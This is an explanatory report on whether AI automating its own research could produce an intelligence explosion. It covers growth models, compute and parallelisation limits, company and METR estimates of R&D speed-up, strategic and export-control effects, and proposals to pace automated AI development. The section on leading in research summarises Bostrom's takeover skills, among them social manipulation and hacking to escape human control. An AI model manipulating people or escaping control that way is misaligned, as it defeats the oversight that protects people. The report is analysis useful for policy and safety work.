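I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, made the basic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", which could design better ones still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

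Good's argument shows that machines could keep improving, but not that the improvement would speed up, because it leaves out diminishing returns. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 50% better. If that uses up the easiest improvements, the next machine might be only 25% better than the successor, the one after that 12.5% better, and so on. Every machine would be better than the last, but none would be more than 2.4 times as good as the first. For an intelligence explosion, each machine's extra ability has to more than make up for the extra difficulty of the next improvement.

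### A feedback loop through better algorithms

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model whether AI's growing ability can outpace diminishing returns. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers find ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700.

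Better algorithms make the next AI model more capable, and a more capable model finds further improvements faster. Existing algorithms also affect the search directly, through the exponent φ in the idea production function. AI progress keeps speeding up if:

$$\phi + a \times b > 1$$

The parameter a is the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithms become 1% more efficient, and b is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when AI becomes 1% more capable. If φ is 0.4, a is 2 and b is 0.4, then φ + ab is 1.2. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency then raises the yearly flow of improvements by 1.2%, so the growth rate rises as algorithms improve. If b were only 0.2, φ + ab would be 0.8 and the growth rate would fall.

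When the sum is above one, progress speeds up even if the company hires nobody and buys no more chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. When the sum is below one, research is still faster than it would be without AI, but the growth rate falls unless the company adds people or chips.

The sum can exceed one even if AI does only part of AI research. Full automation doesn't guarantee that it will, because a laboratory run entirely by AI could still slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements rose quickly enough.

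### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. They calculate that the condition holds only if one more point on the index raises AI research productivity by at least 15%.

This figure comes from two historical trends. First, algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and computing power that companies put into research, so each 1% increase in research effort has accompanied a gain of about 1% in efficiency. Second, doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. For progress to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must add at least 1% to research effort, so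 a whole point must add about 15%.

Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this test, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers more productive. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Sixteen successive gains of 9% would also multiply output by about four, while gains of 15% would multiply it by more than nine.

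The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period since early 2025. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research also needs computing power, so a company's research doesn't become four times as productive when its researchers get four times as much done. But the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows at the largest AI companies, and estimates range from about 2.5 times to 10 times a year. The threshold would be 18% at 2.5 times and 7% at 10 times, in which case a gain of 9% per point would be enough. Two of the co-authors, in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

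### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. Neither can replace the other. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks that people still do would slow down the rest. If it only learned new tasks, a company with a fixed number of chips would have to spread them over more work. Acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough to overcome diminishing returns.

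Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that AI has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. On Tadepalli's assumptions, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before.

In the central estimate, capability improves about 3.5 times as fast as it needs to for acceleration to sustain itself, and efficiency improves 1.07 times as fast as it needs to. Both figures could plausibly be below one. Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability that it will happen. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, but it did in 85% of the fifth where efficiency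 improved fastest.

The capability estimate may be too optimistic. If each doubling automated 60% of the remaining work, three doublings would automate 94% of it in just over a year. That is hard to believe for work such as choosing a research direction. The estimate relies on the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, and those tasks are probably tidier than most research. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments.

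### Computing power for experiments

AI companies use far more computing power to try out ideas than to train the models they sell. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for R&D in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, many of the new researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Careful thinking could replace some experiments, but the one study that tried to measure how many was inconclusive.

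Some improvements also help mainly in very large training runs. Hans Gundlach and co-authors estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. If a company stopped adding chips, better algorithms might therefore soon make little difference. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more hopeful explanation, that developers had little reason to look for algorithms that suit small training runs while computing power was growing fast. If so, AI systems doing research with a fixed supply of chips might find many that people had ignored.

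AI agents can also run out of easy improvements. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found savings cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per attempt. The returns to paying human experts fell much more slowly. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, better code can at most make it twice as fast.

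Companies can relieve the shortage through the economic loop described earlier, by selling better models to pay for more chips. That takes longer, because chips and data centres take time to build.

### How many researchers can work at once

Even with enough chips, a company can't make progress arbitrarily fast by adding researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its output in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

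AI research has similar delays. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once without making each one much shorter. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, and to learn from and combine one another's results.

Most growth models leave this limit out. They allow for some duplication through the exponent λ, but assume that enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. Trammell argues that the result depends on how quickly people and AI find ways to use more researchers at once. If these methods improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual models still hold. If they improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still happen but takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

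AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because a new copy can start with everything the others know. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did, because they would all have had the same biases. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

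Hardly anyone has studied how large this limit is. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time and recording when extra agents stop helping.

### Data and human judgement

Some apparent progress in algorithms may come from better data, and the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of it does. Developers can gain from filtering out bad training text only once, but they can keep making new practice problems for models to learn from, and AI could help write them.

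Human judgement is harder to replace. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments but is still much worse than they are at choosing goals. Newer models did better in the tests of research judgement described earlier, but mostly at comparing or choosing experiments on problems that people had set.

Anthropic argues that AI research can speed up greatly even if AI doesn't produce major new ideas, because those ideas arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. If setting directions takes 5% of researchers' time and AI does the rest, each researcher could direct up to 20 times as much work.

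That figure holds only if people don't have to check what AI produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at the company. Anthropic now has Claude review code too. In a test on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website, leaving the rest for people to find.

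### Narrow and broad gains

An AI company could overcome all these limits and still do little for other technologies, because the feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy.

Suppose algorithms become ten times as efficient in a year. If each doubling of efficiency makes AI 50% better at optimising code but only 5% better at planning laboratory experiments, AI ends the year nearly four times as good at optimising code but only 18% better at planning experiments. AI research would speed up greatly and biology hardly at all. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if their gains from better algorithms did not shrink too quickly as algorithms improved.

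Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. AI improves most easily at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and AI research includes many such tasks. A computer can quickly measure whether new code trains a model faster, but it may take years to find out whether a drug acts on the right target. A narrow acceleration could still help mathematics, software and the parts of chemistry that researchers can do on a computer.

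AI research aimed at narrow goals could also produce broad improvements. For example, an AI trying to raise test scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help most in fields where data are scarce, such as much of materials science. But even with broadly capable AI, clinical trials and factory construction would take time, so the rest of technology would probably speed up less than AI research.

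### What AI companies report

Most of the evidence on AI research comes from the companies that do it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. It says Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude counts as leading a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude does at least large parts of the task in more than 90% of the work, including that 26%. It doesn't work fully independently in any area that Anthropic measured.

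To calculate these shares, Anthropic sorted its research into 378 types of task and weighted each by the staff time spent on it, as Tadepalli explains. The index therefore measures how much work Claude does rather than how much faster Anthropic's models improve. The speed-up could be small despite a high share if Claude mostly leads tasks that matter little to the final model. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to assess work done by AI carries risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

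In Anthropic's other figures, the gains are largest on tasks with a clear score. In one test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In a research project on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one, two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

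OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", by its own measurements. The company uses this term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

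Google has reported smaller but more concrete savings from AlphaEvolve, its system for evolving better programs. In 2025 Google DeepMind said AlphaEvolve had found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. It also sped up part of the code used to train Gemini, cutting training time by 1%. These savings are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but they have little effect on the pace of AI progress, since the world's AI computing capacity has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, or about 0.7% every two days.

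The evidence on harder research tasks is less encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues cite company reports in which recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. They also cite a study by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra of four attempts to have AI do research on its own. It found weaknesses in the AI's judgement and execution, but four attempts are too few to show how often AI fails.

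### Is AI progress speeding up?

In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version put the speed-up just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read both versions, later said that the public one understated the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

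Newer evidence supports a figure of about two. METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

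METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7 times, but METR also included models that the company had not released. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

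METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. If both of METR's central estimates are right, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help. New methods can also speed up progress without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April 2026 and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

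Outsiders can't check how much of Anthropic's research speedup is due to AI, because the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing the evidence could help other companies speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

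Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls in October, those using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If this doubling were real and the new model scored less than five points above Mythos 5, the gain per point would exceed Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because people gave their answers little thought.

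Even if the answers are accurate, the overall speed-up could be only twofold. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. Further gains would then depend mostly on speeding up that 45%, as Amdahl's law implies.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's models from improving over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion. Its findings also don't show that the acceleration can sustain itself, which would require progress to keep speeding up without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which a company gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. AI could supply the labour to keep the cost down. If extra AI labour produced little without extra chips, a shortage of computing power would soon limit the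 feedback loop.

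## Strategic effects on companies and states

If AI speeds up one company's research, that company may pull ahead of its rivals, and its country may gain on other countries. These are strategic effects, meaning changes in one actor's power relative to another's. Strategic effects can differ greatly from economic value. A tool that lets one country read another's military messages could decide a war even if it adds nothing to economic output. A vaccine that makes every country 1% richer has enormous economic value but doesn't help any country gain on another.

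Some strategic effects add nothing to the economy, as when AI helps one trading firm beat others to trades. A country can also gain on a rival by slowing it down, even if both end up poorer.

### Leading in research

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked which skills would help an AI system to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's notes on the book, lists six:

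- Intelligence amplification, to make itself more intelligent
- Strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- Social manipulation, to win support and escape human control
- Hacking, to steal money and computers or to escape
- Technology research, to create weapons, surveillance or space transport
- Economic productivity, to earn money for everything else

In Bostrom's list of six skills, finance belongs mainly under economic productivity, and games don't appear. Intelligence amplification has a special role because an AI system that is very good at AI research could use it to acquire the other five skills. Similarly, a company or state that automates AI research first could turn its lead into better hacking or weapons. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage.

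This argument assumes that skill at AI research carries over to other tasks. It probably carries over to hacking fairly quickly, because a computer can check whether an attack works. A new weapon also needs materials, factories and field tests, so a lead in AI research would take longer to become a military lead.

### Spreading a technology through the economy

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that national power depends less on who invents a general-purpose technology than on who spreads it most widely. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that a technology has a significant effect only when it reaches its potential users, which for a technology like electricity include almost every industry.

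Japan is one of Ding's examples. In the 1980s it led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the US. According to *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, the US did better because it had many more software engineers and computer scientists, who could put computers to use throughout the economy. Ding thinks the US is now better placed than China to spread AI skills, though he acknowledges that such forecasts are speculative.

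A few historical cases can't settle the matter. Japan also suffered a financial crash and an ageing population, and earlier technologies did not help to invent their successors as much as AI might. But if Ding is right, AI in ordinary banks, hospitals and factories could matter more to a country's power than owning the best laboratory. That would give Erdil and Barnett's broad automation a strategic importance that Bostrom's list leaves out.

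Ding and Bostrom may both be right, but about different kinds of power. A cyberattack needs one capable model and perhaps a few people, but raising a country's productivity means changing how millions of people work, which can take decades.

### Which applications are strategic assets

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a formula for how much attention an asset deserves from a government:

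$$\text{strategic level} = \text{importance} \times \text{externality} \times \text{nationalization}$$

Importance is how useful an asset is militarily or economically. Connor Wright's summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) contrasts oil that fuels a navy with cotton for high fashion. An externality is an effect on people other than the buyer and seller, such as a spillover from research. Nationalization is how much countries compete for these effects. Medical research scores low on nationalization because rival countries can use its discoveries too.

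Ding and Dafoe describe three ways an asset can have strategic externalities. An early lead may grow because newcomers face high costs, an asset may benefit a whole economy or army, or a country may depend on a few suppliers who could cut it off.

They don't score individual uses of AI, so the ratings below are rough judgments.

| Use of AI | Importance | Externality | Nationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
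| AI research | High | High, because advances help to produce further advances | Medium, because rivals can copy much of the work |
| Medical research | High | High | Low, because discoveries spread across borders |
| Chip design | High | High, because many industries use better chips | High while few companies can make the best chips |
| Finance | Medium | Low for fast trading, higher for business lending | Medium, because better lending mostly helps local firms |
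| Games | Low | Low today, though graphics processors had large spillovers | Low, because companies sold those processors worldwide |

The formula multiplies the three factors, so a very low score on one can cancel high scores on the others. Medical research is worth far more to humanity than faster trading, but neither gives a country much power over its rivals. Chip design scores high on all three.

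### How a lead grows and shrinks

Suppose a follower is four months behind a leader, and AI then doubles the leader's pace but not the follower's. Over the next year, the leader makes 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace, and the follower makes 12. The gap grows from 4 to 16 months of work at the follower's pace. But the follower is only eight months behind in calendar time, because the leader did those 16 months of work in eight.

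This example assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, the follower can read published results, hire the leader's staff, steal a model, or train a model on the outputs of a better one (distillation). The table shows what happens if such copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month.

| Share of the gap closed each month | Gap after one year | Gap after three years |
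|---|---|---|
| None | 16 months | 40 months |
| 5% | 11 months | 17 months |
| 10% | 8 months | 10 months |
| 25% | 4 months | 4 months |

A larger lead gives the follower more to copy. If copying closes 10% of the gap each month, the gap stops growing at ten months, because the follower then closes one month of it every month, as much as the leader adds. But if the leader's acceleration sustained itself, its pace would keep rising and the gap could grow without limit.

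Shared suppliers also reduce the gap. If half of the leader's speed-up came from better chips that the follower could buy too, the gap after a year would be 10 months of work at the old pace instead of 16, even if the follower copied nothing. A leader can limit copying by keeping its best models and methods to itself, but doing so gives up some revenue.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how far followers lag. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and seven points. The increase is too small to show that the leaders are pulling away.

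The true lag may be longer than Epoch AI's estimate. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Applying that factor to Epoch's estimate would give a lag of nearly eight months. However, people who run private tests often use Chinese models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse than the originals. None of these comparisons can include models that companies have not let outsiders test.

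A lead of a few months in AI doesn't necessarily give a country much power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, and why it should outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances. The value of a lead depends on the application. Four months could matter a great deal in hacking if defenders take longer than that to repair their software, but would hardly matter in drug design, where clinical trials take years.

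### Thresholds for AI research

AI companies already single out AI research in their safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that require extra safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would.

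The "Critical" level requires full automation of AI research. One sign would be developing new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If a leader's pace rose fivefold, the follower in the example would be 52 months of work behind after a year without copying the leader. METR estimated Anthropic's pace in October 2026 at about twice its earlier pace. Anthropic's 2025 policy included a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.

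Neither company set a threshold for finance or games. But the companies wrote these frameworks to prevent serious harm, so the areas they chose are only indirect evidence of what shifts power between companies or states.

Competition can also weaken the thresholds, making their protection least certain when companies are competing most closely. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

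### Export controls on chips

Governments have concentrated on chips, which are easier to control than algorithms because few companies can make the best ones. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies can still rent remote access to these chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that such access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

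On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this practice. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries must identify their users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that the rule took effect immediately, while Singh gives 19 November as the start date.

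Export controls on chips can widen a lead by slowing the follower. If they cut the follower's pace by a quarter, a four-month gap would grow to seven months after a year. They also cost Nvidia sales, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the US.

It isn't clear how much US chip export controls have slowed China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that four Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia chips that the US bans from export to China. If he is right, the controls have failed to stop banned chips from being used to develop AI models, which is the use it matters most to prevent. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access to chips, and senators have proposed tracking chips and pressing allies to match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

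### The Genesis Mission

The US government is also trying to speed up its own research. President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. The mission aims to connect AI systems with supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data. Its goal is to double the productivity and impact of US research within ten years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission*. That would require growth of about 7% a year.

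The mission's director, Darío Gil, has predicted that AI could speed up scientific research a hundredfold, and cites competition with China as a reason to move quickly (Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026)). In Benjamin Jones's model, with θ at −1 and a fixed budget, a hundredfold speed-up would require AI to become infinitely productive at tasks that make up 90% of research spending. The official goal of doubling productivity is much more plausible.

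About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have contributed another $2.5 billion, partly as computing power and model access, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. The total is less than 1% of annual private R&D spending in the US. The first year's awards went to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

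Funding for 2027 was still unsettled in late November. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered at most about $468 million for Genesis-related work. Diverting money from other science to Genesis would not add to total research effort, but Gil disputes reports that his office has been doing this (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

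By Ding and Dafoe's criteria, the mission's strategic effect depends on what it discovers. Published results in basic science would also help rivals. The mission's work on critical minerals and microelectronics could give the US a more lasting advantage by making it less dependent on foreign suppliers.

### Proposals to slow automated AI research

While the Genesis Mission tries to speed up science, many AI researchers want the ability to slow one part of it, automated AI development. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this work. According to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, it has more than 1,300 signatories.

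The statement doesn't call for an immediate pause, and its signatories disagree about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than respond to a crisis in a panic (The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

Signatories argue that competition keeps each company from slowing down alone. Only the company that waits loses customers and staff, while everyone shares the gain in safety. As Leo Gao of OpenAI put it, "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*).

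More detailed proposals followed in the autumn. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek a global agreement. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on AI development that companies would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He did not say where the first limit should be, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

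On 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, they include independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop its successors. Anthropic itself waits 14 days.

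In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest thresholds for when automated AI research becomes too dangerous. Once research crossed a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI. If Ding is right about national power, this shift might weaken a country only slightly and could even strengthen it. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

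By the end of November 2026, no US law had put these proposals into effect. Legislation had largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban superintelligent AI. Trump opposes broad restrictions.

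### Whether restraint helps rivals

Trump's main objection to an AI slowdown is that the US must not lose its lead over China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) also opposes a slowdown.

Amodei also wants to keep the lead, and he opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks the US can slow down without being overtaken if it also tightens controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, protects models from theft and restricts distillation.

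Whether he is right depends on how fast each side is moving. If a leader that finishes a model every 90 days had to wait another 90 days before using each one, its pace would halve. If it had been moving twice as fast as a foreign follower, the two would then move at the same speed, and a four-month lead would hold. If it had been moving at the same speed as the follower, that lead would disappear after eight months. The real loss would probably be smaller, as with Anthropic's 14-day wait.

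METR's estimate compares Anthropic with its own past rather than with Chinese companies, so it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. The fairly stable lag of open models suggests that followers have roughly kept up. If they did so mainly by copying, a slower leader would give them less to copy. They could then catch up, but they would need their own discoveries to get ahead.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei suggests and leaves more room for caution. An agreement with China would reduce the risk of being overtaken, but each side would need a way to verify that the other was complying. China's initial response was hostile. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

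## How to assess an application's effect on the pace of progress

People deciding which uses of AI to fund, slow down or leave alone need to estimate how much each one changes the pace of progress. Few studies measure this directly, and they more often measure how much people do with a tool or how many tasks an AI model can complete. The seven steps below turn such measurements into an estimate of the effect on a technology. Many of the examples come from software, because programmers' tools record most of their work and AI has spread quickly in that field.

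### Step 1: Choose the outcome

An assessment should track how fast an application improves something people want, such as medical treatments or the price of computing. For treatments, one measure is the number of effective ones approved each year. The main error is to measure activity instead. Activity is easy to count, but AI often raises it far more than it raises results.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a large difference between the two. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, an agent that works alongside the programmer, and an agent that works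 alone.

| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared on three of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any, judging by ratings and downloads. The extra apps may be poor, or users may take time to find them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use.

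Activity can be even less informative when there is a target for it, because people may change how they work to raise the count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes also increased faster than pull requests as a whole.

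He and colleagues therefore think the extra work was real, but they could not measure what it achieved. Some of it may not have lasted. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* that programmers later changed more of the code that AI agents contributed than of the code that people wrote.

AI research has a similar gap between activity and results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a roughly eightfold rise in the lines of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In August 2026, Anthropic estimated that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two.

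### Step 2: List the tasks

The list of tasks should cover everything between a new idea and the chosen outcome, and give the share of time or money that each task takes. The main error is to define tasks so broadly that nobody can say whether AI does them. For example, the US government's database of about 1,000 jobs lists "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software" as one task of a computer scientist, though it could describe nearly everything an AI researcher does.

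Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a more detailed list for AI research, with more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow a project through its stages. One category covers operational tasks such as watching training for problems, keeping large groups of chips working, and keeping released models reliable. The researchers split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They also separated out tasks that need judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how well AI does them.

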